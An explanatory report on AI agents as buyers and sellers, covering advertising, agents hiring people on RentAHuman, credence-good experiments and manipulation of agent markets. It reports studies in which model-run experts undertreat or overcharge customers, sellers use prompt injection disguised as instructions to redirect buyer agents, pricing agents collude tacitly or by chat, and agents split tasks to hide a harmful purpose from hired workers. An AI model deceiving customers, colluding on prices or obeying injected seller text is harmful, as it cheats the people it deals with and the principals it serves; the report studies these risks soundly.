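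There is little good evidence on the results of using AI to buy and run advertising, and much of it comes from companies selling the tools. The advertising company Magnite reported that an agent cut the set-up time for one French video campaign by 70% (Rijo, 2026, *Magnite's first EMEA agentic test cuts CTV setup time 70%*), but faster set-up doesn't show that the advertisements sold more cars. In a survey by the measurement company DoubleVerify, the share of marketers using third-party AI bidding rose from 42% to 50% in a year, but manual work fell by only 14 minutes a week, to about ten hours (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). Another vendor-backed survey found that 92% of practitioners claimed success with AI, but only 27% could quantify it precisely (Rijo, 2026, *Sprinklr opens beta of six AI agents that turn briefs into campaigns*).

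Simulations can show whether an agent responds to its own results. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped two loss-making campaigns and cut the remaining campaign's budget to $2 a day. That campaign then made a profit of $151.82 after advertising costs. GLM-5.2 also recognised its losses but did not consistently change its budgets in response.

### Several agents and one person

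When an agent needs a fact that only its principal knows, it uses the principal's attention rather than money to get it. Under Dong and colleagues' rule for when to ask the user, the agent weighs each question separately. But a person who supervises several agents can answer only so many questions, and each answer keeps the other agents waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) quantifies the loss from that delay.

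In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact. In every period it can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, carry on while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. A central controller tries to minimise delay to each task, searching, the interruption from each question, and the time taken to answer.

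To price shared attention, Wang and colleagues calculate the lowest expected cost of two tasks that share one person, *V*ᵢⱼ, and subtract what each task would cost with a person to itself:

Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ

Suppose two agents have finished all their other work, and each has a question that only the same person can answer. Each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The more urgent question should go first, so the other agent waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each. The price of sharing the person is therefore 2. In general, for two agents in this position, the price is the smaller delay cost divided by *a*, the fraction of time the person is available.

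No fixed ranking of the questions is always best. In one example, the person is always available, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, and task B is less urgent but its fact probably isn't. With only these two tasks, answering A first costs 6.100 and answering B first costs 6.135. Adding a third task that only the person can resolve reverses the order, with a cost of 7.650 for answering A first and 7.360 for answering B first. It is then better to search the records for A's fact, because the search will probably succeed and free the person for the third task.

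Asking fewer questions is not always better. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. In one example, letting an agent withdraw its question lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues' policy adds up the prices for all pairs of tasks and chooses the action with the lowest estimated total cost. They compared it with simpler rules in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks:

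| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, ignoring delay to other tasks | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

In small groups of tasks, most of the gain came from weighing searches against questions sensibly, and pricing the delay to others added only a little. Pricing the delay helped more in larger groups. Pairwise prices saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with the method that ignored the delay.

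The study also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out simulated purchasing tasks, with a script playing the human. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, pairwise prices saved an average of 11.2% over the method that ignored delay, though savings varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two methods cost the same. The study's model assumes that every answer is correct and that the controller knows how often the person is available. When the controller underestimated the person's availability, ignoring delay worked slightly better on average.

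### Who pays for the viewer's time

The price in this model is only a number that a controller uses to coordinate agents with the same principal. Agents with different principals have no such controller. In advertising, the buyer pays the seller of the slot, but the people who spend time on the advertisement usually receive nothing, so their lost time is an externality.

Suppose an advertisement takes three seconds to watch and 10,000 people see it. Together they spend about 8.3 hours, which is worth $100 if they value their time at $12 an hour. An advertiser that expects to gain $30 would pay $20 for the slot, even though the viewers lose more than the advertiser and the seller gain combined.

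Viewers often get something in return, such as a free article or news of a product they want. But the price of the slot may not reflect how much of their time an advertisement takes. The 2024 survey reports that when advertisements burden viewers, second-price auctions can lose their one-half guarantee and produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. Suitable minimum prices restore a guarantee. In the example, a minimum of $100 would keep the advertisement out, but if another advertiser paid it, the money would still go to the seller.

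### Making senders pay

Direct messages have an even weaker price signal, because an agent can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take little computing time for one email but a great deal for a million. In 2004, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash instead proposed a payment to the recipient, called an attention bond.

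The recipient sets the size of the bond, and a stranger must put that amount into escrow to get a message through. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it as compensation. If *g* is what the sender expects to gain, *b* is the bond and *s* is the chance of losing it, sending is worthwhile only when

*g* > *sb*

Suppose a marketing agent expects to make 10 cents per message and recipients demand a $2 bond. If recipients keep the bond 95% of the time, each message costs the agent $1.90 on average, so it stops sending them. A former colleague with welcome news gets the $2 back. A flat $2 fee would discourage the colleague too.

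Recipients could keep every bond, even from senders they were glad to hear from. They would gain $2 each time but might stop receiving useful messages, so they would be most tempted when the sender is unlikely to write again. The bond also doesn't account for delays to other people in the queue. If a toxicologist reads only ten messages a day, an extra one delays somebody else's, and by Wang and colleagues' reasoning the price should be higher on busy days.

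A more serious objection is that bonds favour rich senders. If town councillors and other officials each ask for a $20 bond, a residents' group with $100 can have five messages waiting at a time, while a property developer with $100,000 can have 5,000. The developer may also be willing to lose every bond for a chance at a valuable planning permit. As with the toxicologist's auction, the price reflects senders' ability to pay rather than how much their messages matter.

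Refunds reduce this problem, because a poor sender whose messages are welcome can use the same $20 again. But the sender still has to find the money and risk losing it. The councillor could exempt constituents or give every sender a few free messages, but an agent with many identities could collect a free allowance for each one. Puzzles don't require cash for each message, but they favour whoever has the most computing power, which probably includes the companies that run AI agents.

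### Advertising read by software

If agents read the advertisement in the earlier example, they would save the 10,000 viewers their 8.3 hours, but the advertiser would no longer get the human attention it paid for. Bandara and colleagues argue that the web's advertising model assumes human readers, whereas an agent can finish a task without its principal visiting the page. They cite an estimate from mid-2025 that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it referred to a website. This ratio shows how little traffic publishers got back from being crawled. It doesn't measure how many advertisements agents read, because crawling for training or search is different from reading a page for someone.

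Agents are still a minority of readers. In a survey of 7,675 people, 8% of US adults said they used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). But agents mostly visit pages that matter to advertisers. According to the security company HUMAN, 85% of agents' requests in October 2026 went to product and search pages, and Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of all agent requests (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Changes to these two companies' software could therefore alter how most agents treat advertisements.

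Agents can also distort the prices that advertisers pay to reach people. Suppose 2% of people who click on an advertisement buy something, and each sale earns $50, so a click from a person is worth $1. If a fifth of clicks come from agents that only compare prices and never buy, the average value of a click falls to 80 cents. An autobidder that can't distinguish agents from people would cut its bids by 20%, including those for human viewers.

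An agent with instructions to buy today could be worth more to an advertiser than a person who is browsing. An image or a catchy tune may have little influence on the agent, but a verified price or delivery date might. TIME's factual advertisements for agents are based on this idea. Advertisers could also pay per sale instead of per view, so it would no longer matter whether a person or an agent saw the advertisement. Sellers would still have a reason to steer the agent's choice by less honest means.

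Websites paid per view would have to replace the income they lose when agents visit instead of people and advertisers refuse to pay for those visits. A site that earns $10 per thousand views makes one cent from each human view. Charging agents Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 a page would recover at most a tenth of that.

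## Buying human expertise and labour

Some information isn't available online, even for a fee. Suppose the farm cooperative's agent has decided to irrigate, but the sensor on a distant pump has stopped reporting. The agent needs someone to check the pump in person, and it can search for that person on RentAHuman, a marketplace that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people.

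### A hire on RentAHuman

The agent connects to RentAHuman through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol. It can then search profiles by location and hourly rate (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). If one person clearly suits the job, the agent sends a message. Otherwise it posts a bounty that describes the task, the price and the proof required, and waits for applications.

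For a direct hire, the agent deposits the money in escrow with the platform before the work starts. According to Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman*, which reproduces instructions for agents, the platform releases the money to the worker two days after the deadline if the agent has neither released it sooner nor opened a dispute.

The worker drives to the pump and uploads a photograph, perhaps stamped with the time and location. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* tells buyers to check the evidence against the task before releasing payment. Becher reports that an agent can do this check and trigger the payment itself. The platform takes a cut of each payout.

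Escrow protects the worker from a buyer that has no money, but the buyer still judges the work. It also doesn't protect someone who does the job while applying for it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, describe a test in which one of them applied for a bounty to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The buyer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this is common, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" in their sample had no worker assigned. But some of those buyers may have closed a bounty they no longer needed.

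### Many workers and few jobs

RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026. Creating a profile is free, so this number measures interest in work rather than work done. In March, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers, Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every hundred workers. Becher also cites a *Wired* journalist who found the search for work "fruitless" even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour.

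Some registered workers can't take jobs. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up out of curiosity and learning that bounties were not available in Iran.

The platform's count of bounties can mislead too. In February its homepage gave the total as 12,049. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public bounty on 20 February and found 303. A single bounty can have up to 500 places for workers, and together the 303 had exactly 12,049. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of these places, although the median bounty had 29 applications. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched two rival sites in May and found one listing on the first and none on the second.

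It is unclear how many of the buyers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 bounties (32.7%) to programmatic channels, 47 through the Model Context Protocol and 52 through the ordinary API, but a person can use either channel and a bot can operate the website.

Some accounts behaved like software. One posted 20 bounties under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Another, called "Cursor Agent", seemed to be a coding assistant hiring people for parts of software projects. Workers could not rely on the platform's own label, which described the buyer as human in 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 from programmatic channels. By May the label was more varied, but of the 779 task listings YeckehZaare analysed, only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot.

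### Abuse and screening

Two coders independently judged whether each of the 303 bounties was a security concern. Mehta and Deshkumar report their agreement as κ = 0.86, using the standard formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of bounties on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. The reported figure looks too high, because the coders disagreed on 24 bounties. If each coder flagged about a sixth of the sample, κ would be about 0.72, which is still substantial agreement.

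The coders sorted the abuse into six classes: creating accounts fraudulently, impersonating someone professionally, gathering information about places or people, faking social media activity, getting past login checks, and exploiting referral bonuses. Mehta and Deshkumar write in their abstract that these services were offered at a median of $25 per worker, but $25 is the median for all bounties, including harmless ones. The medians for the six classes ranged from $1 to $60.

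Some of the bounties the coders counted as abuse look harmless. Seven of the 12 bounties in the largest class, information gathering, came from an automated system that paid people to phone a public library and ask about its opening hours. The coders also flagged a request to hand someone a cold drink in Barcelona. Such tasks show what an agent could arrange, but they are weak evidence that anyone intended harm.

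Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, one of which looks for requests to move the conversation to another messaging service. Of all 303 bounties, 52 (17.2%) matched at least one rule. The coders had judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless, although the breakdown into six classes accounts for only 35. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the bounties they tested them on. A buyer could also evade most of the rules by rewording a request.

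Paid abuse on hiring sites is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved such abuse. The studies used different definitions, so we can't tell from them which site is worse, but nothing here suggests that a marketplace for agents attracts more abuse than an ordinary one. Agents do reduce the effort required, since software can recruit a hundred people without talking to any of them.

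### What workers have to prove

An agent can't visit the pump, so it has to rely on the worker's evidence. Providing that evidence can burden the worker more than the price suggests. YeckehZaare had two coders read 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and had a third settle their disagreements. Removing advertisements and other entries that were not tasks left 779 listings.

| Requirement | Share of listings |
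|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of a personal account | 24.4% |
| Repeated checks or availability | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5. A request for a photograph of the pump would score 3, with 2 points for the photograph and 1 because the worker has to go there. Also asking for proof of identity would raise the score to 5. Of all the listings, 56.2% scored 4 or 5. The share was similar for buyers labelled as agents or bots (58.3%) and buyers labelled human (55.9%).

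The scores measure what a listing requires, not the harm to workers. They also don't separate proof of the work from the work itself. If the job is to photograph a shop, requiring the photograph as proof adds no burden. The listings also don't show who got paid. Buyers had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, but a cancelled listing may never have had a worker.

The requirements suggest that workers bear much of the risk. A worker may have travelled, shown an identity document and posted from a personal account before being paid. If the agent then disputes the work, the worker may not get the money, and can't undo the journey or the disclosure. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that once people have applied for a bounty, the platform should stop the buyer from closing it without paying for the work or formally rejecting it. This would protect workers from buyers that disappear, but not from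 an agent that misjudges a good photograph.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Medical treatment, legal advice and many repairs fit this description. For example, a patient's recovery doesn't prove that a toxicologist chose the right antidote, because the patient might have recovered without it. Some results are easier to check, such as whether a pump is running, which a photograph can show. A weather forecast is not a credence good, because the buyer finds out the next day whether it rained.

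An expert can exploit a buyer's ignorance by doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than necessary (overtreatment) or billing for work not done (overcharging). Escrow does not prevent any of this, because the buyer still can't tell whether to release the money. An auction for an expert's hour has the same weakness, because the bids don't measure the quality of the advice, only what buyers will pay for it.

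In March 2026, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* reported a test of such a market in which GPT-5.1 played four experts and the four customers they competed for. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts could tell which. One treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while the other cost $6 and solved both kinds. A customer paid the expert whether or not the treatment worked, gained $10 if it did, and could instead earn $1.60 by staying out of the market.

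The experts set a price for each treatment in advance, under one of three sets of rules:

- With no rules, an expert could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.
- With verifiable treatment, the customer could see which treatment it received, so the expert had to charge the matching price. The expert could still choose the wrong treatment.
- With liability, the expert had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

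The experimenters also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts were given no objective. Others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise their combined payoff.

In theory, verifiable treatment should solve the problem. Suppose an expert charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, and makes $1 on either. The expert then has no reason to lie. If the expert is honest, the customer gains an average of 10 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7) = $5. Customers who compare profit margins should prefer such experts, and competition should force other experts to set equal margins too.

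GPT-5.1's customers decided whether to hire an expert without comparing the expert's margins on the two treatments. In markets that lasted a single round, experts told to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, which gave them the same $3 margin on both treatments, and no customer hired them. Experts with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every customer hired one. A treatment that works half the time and costs $4 earns the customer only $1 on average, so these customers would have done better to hire no one. Liability was the only set of rules under which customers always took part, whatever the experts' instructions.

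Most customers entered the longer markets, which ran for 16 rounds, because experts cut their prices. Customers in these markets could not recognise an expert from one round to the next. The table compares these markets with a 2011 experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

| Experts | Price paid, no rules | Undertreatment, no rules | Undertreatment, verifiable | Possible gain achieved, no rules | Possible gain achieved, verifiable |
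|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $5.35 | 73% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | $4.66 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | $3.95 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | $4.37 | 2% | 0% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | $3.43 | 6% | 3% | 87% | 95% |

The possible gain is the most that trading could add to the combined earnings of experts and customers. When nobody hired them, human experts earned $1.60 and GPT-5.1 experts earned nothing, so the last two columns are better for comparing rules within a row than for comparing people with models.

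One sentence of instructions reduced undertreatment from nearly every case to almost none. But with no rules, experts told to maximise the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money on average, which no real business could sustain.

Verifiable treatment more than doubled the gain among people but reduced it for three of the four kinds of GPT-5.1 expert. Experts with no objective kept undertreating, and customers kept buying because the average price had fallen to $2.70. Letting customers recognise individual experts had no consistent effect either. With no other rules, it raised customers' total income from $103 to $184 when experts had no objective, but cut it from $160 to $55 when experts maximised their own payoff.

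### How far this applies to human experts

These results are better evidence about agents as customers than about the people they might hire. A toxicologist, for example, doesn't get her objectives from a prompt, and she could lose her licence and career if she cheated. In the 2011 experiment, people cheated often but not always, and they cheated less when customers could verify the treatment. An agent that hires human experts should therefore not expect the all-or-nothing pattern of the GPT-5.1 markets.

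The customers' mistake is more likely to carry over to real hires, because there the agent is the customer. If it chooses mainly by price, a human expert can win the job with a low fee and then skimp on the work. The experiment did not test AI customers with human experts, and it used only one model, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Price competition may also work differently with people. In the GPT-5.1 markets with no rules and no objective, each expert who found work served about three of the four customers, compared with 1.5 among people. Unlike software, a toxicologist has limited hours and cannot serve everyone who wants the lowest price.

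Liability looks like the most promising remedy because it worked for every kind of GPT-5.1 expert, but in the experiment it was enforced automatically. A real customer has to prove that the expert did a bad job, which is often impossible because the service is a credence good, meaning that customers cannot readily judge its quality even after receiving it.

### Hiding a task's purpose

A hired person may know little about the buyer's aims, just as the buyer may know little about the quality of the work. Dividing a job into parts is normal, and a worker who checks a shop's address for a mapping company doesn't need to know why. But dividing a job can also conceal a harmful purpose. In JURIST's example, an agent that has to find out a private individual's daily routine could ask several strangers to make one ordinary observation each, and only the agent and its user would see how the answers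 fit together.

JURIST's example is hypothetical, but RentAHuman's bounties already have the features it depends on. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see their instructions but not the purpose behind them. The people who phoned the library, for instance, could not tell what the answers were for. Screening individual bounties would not help much, since each task can be harmless by itself. The platform could look for connections between tasks posted from the same account, although a careful buyer might spread them over several accounts or sites.

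### Who is responsible

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract or a defendant. JURIST says the other party to a worker's contract might be the agent's developer, the business whose account it uses or RentAHuman, and that no law settles which. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* adds that the developer may be anonymous and that the agent may run on computers in another country. A worker with a good claim for unpaid wages could therefore have nobody to sue.

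It is also uncertain whether these workers are employees. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *participation agreement*, which covers an older market for small online tasks, makes workers independent contractors responsible for their own legal compliance. Such a clause may not be decisive. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because of how tightly Uber controlled their work. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. But courts disagree even about drivers, and in January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion from the UK Supreme Court.

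Criminal responsibility usually depends on what each person knew and intended. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies mainly UK law to AI agents that hire people. Under the principle of the innocent agent, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is not guilty, and the law treats the person who used them as the offender. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of the child's murder.

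A worker who knows that a task is part of a crime can be guilty, and one who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty. A user who tells an agent to commit a crime is responsible even if other people carry it out.

Criminal responsibility is hard to assign when a user asks for something legal, such as making money, and the agent chooses a criminal method. The user did not intend the crime, the workers may not have known about it and the agent can't stand trial. Krook thinks the developer would usually escape liability too, leaving nobody responsible for the crime, unless the developer foresaw the danger and did nothing about it. Platforms may also avoid liability if their terms disclaim responsibility for what agents post, according to JURIST.

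Krook proposes that users and workers face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, and that developers face it for harm to the public. He rejects punishing the agent itself because a user could start a new copy. Strict liability would give users a reason to supervise their agents, but it is harder to justify for workers, who often see only one part of the job and can't find out what the rest is for.

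## How buyers and sellers manipulate agent markets

An agent chooses from the listings, offers and bids that other parties show it, so a seller can win its business without improving the product, by changing what the agent sees or when it sees it. Buyers can also distort a market by agreeing not to outbid one another, buying up scarce supply or placing orders they mean to cancel. Nearly all the evidence on these tactics comes from simulated markets, so it shows what agents will do or be deceived by, but not how often this happens in real purchases.

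### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study trade between agents. Each customer and each business has its own agent. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for the one it accepts. In one version customers want meals from Mexican restaurants, and in another they want work from contractors. The smaller markets have 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones have 100 and 300, all invented.

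Each customer's result is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with parking. The meal is worth $20, so paying $8 for it gives a utility of $12, and paying $12 gives a utility of $8. Paying $8 at a restaurant without parking gives a utility of −$8, because fit is 0 and the meal adds no value.

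The experiments covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. When the directory gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the maximum total utility. With an ordinary search tool, more options led to worse outcomes. In the larger restaurant market, showing agents 100 search results instead of three cut total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

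Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 never accepted any other. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third offers, a ratio of 4.5.

With agents like these, a restaurant that instantly offers the meal for $12 would usually beat one that offers it for $8 a moment later, so a restaurant would gain more from responding faster than from lowering its price. A customer whose agent takes the first acceptable offer loses nothing if the later ones are no better. But taking the first offer may explain part of the damage from long search results, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

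The experimenters then let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, adding text disguised as instructions to the agent to choose that business or avoid its rivals. None of this had much effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, but the more forceful injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked well on the two smaller models.

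Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the hardest model to fool with false text and one of the most likely to take the first offer. An operator that tests an agent only against false text could miss that answering quickly is an easier way to exploit it.

### Position, labels and wording

Sellers and platforms can also use a page of search results to steer an agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the positions, labels, prices and ratings to separate the effect of each.

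All three models preferred products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it, up from 4.5%. The models were also less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and strongly favoured those that the platform labelled "Overall Pick".

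| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection with "Sponsored" (10% without) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of selection with "Overall Pick" (10% without) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that "Overall Pick" offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that the top row offsets | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |

The price figures come from a statistical model that gives each product a score. If a label adds *β* to the score, and the score falls by *γ* times the natural logarithm of the price, the label offsets a price rise of

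*e*^(*β*/*γ*) − 1

For Claude, *β* is 1.060 for the "Overall Pick" label and *γ* is 1.623, so the label offsets a 92% price increase. A seller with the label could charge $19.20 for an item and be as likely to sell it to Claude as at $10 without the label.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller can suddenly gain or lose customers without changing anything.

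Sellers can also tailor their wording to an agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. These products' market shares rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points.

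Position bias persists in 2026, although the most biased models are now small ones. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to price and quality instead. Some of the other 23 models had a milder bias, including one that chose the first-listed hotel 80.7% of the time. These tests varied the order on a page, so they don't show whether newer models still accept the first offer to arrive.

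The models in *PriceBench* also had very different preferences. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500 more. A well-reviewed hotel that could tell which model was booking could charge Nano more. The principal might never know, because the agent would still return with a room that met the request.

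In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much individual sales phrases are worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a phrase such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six phrases or combinations of phrases each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Most of the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o. Some of this premium may be reasonable, because a true claim about popularity or expert approval gives the buyer information.

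### Bidding rings

Buyers can cheat in an auction by forming a bidding ring, an agreement not to compete with each other. Suppose three agents value a machine hour at $10, $9 and $4. In an honest second-price auction, the first agent wins and pays the second-highest bid, $9. If the top two agents form a ring, the second stays out and the first pays only $4. The seller loses $5, which the ring can share. If the winner pays its partner $2.50, the winner's gain rises from $1 to $3.50 and the partner's from nothing to $2.50.

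The hour still goes to the agent that values it most, so this ring only shifts money. A ring whose members take turns winning would sometimes give the hour to the agent that values it at $9, which wastes $1. The loss could be larger if low prices lead sellers to stop offering machine time.

The second-price rule, which makes honest bidding safe, also makes this ring stable. The first agent still bids its full $10, so its partner would have to bid more than $10 to win, and would then pay $10 for an hour it values at $9. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner would bid just enough to beat the outsider, perhaps $4.10. Its partner could then bid $4.20 and gain $4.80, more than its $2.50 share. First-price rings therefore need a way to punish cheats, such as refusing to collude with them in later auctions.

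### Collusion between language models

Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement, by limiting how hard it competes as long as its rivals do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales but could not send messages. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

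Prices settled above the competitive level both when the instructions repeated that profit mattered and when they added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first version, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A business could therefore cause collusion unintentionally by including an ordinary sentence about profit in its instructions.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning of a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results hold for GPT-5.2 and that agents behave similarly in first-price auctions, where collusion means bidding too little, so the problem extends to agents that buy.

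In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran the pricing test with four sellers and newer, low-cost models. Each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that drops to 1.50 earns 0.34 until the others react, and under full competition each earns 0.08. If the others respond by competing, undercutting gains a seller 0.14 once and loses it 0.12 in every later round, so it is unprofitable when two or more rounds remain.

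Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers achieved:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Models running the four sellers | Share of extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
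| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. All four models ran with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger versions.

Having sellers use different models did not reliably prevent collusion. On average, mixed markets were not statistically significantly less collusive than those where all sellers used the same model, and the mix of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and kept prices high, while its rivals settled a few cents below it and took more customers. A regulator that looked only for the seller leading prices up would miss the sellers that profited most.

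In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that differences in sellers' goals and access to data reduced collusion more than differences in model size. Two agents based on DeepSeek-R1, both told to care about long-run profit, charged 22% above the competitive price. This fell to 10% when one was told to care only about short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one had almost no effect. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four Claude sellers colluded much more than these four DeepSeek-R1 sellers, so no single number of sellers is safe for every model.

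Letting agents talk makes collusion easier to start. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 experiment that mainly used GPT-4.1, sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. A forum report, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes agents using a chat channel to agree on minimum prices and take turns at profitable trades. The report rated 75% of games with Grok 4 as seriously collusive, compared with 32% of games with Claude Sonnet 4.

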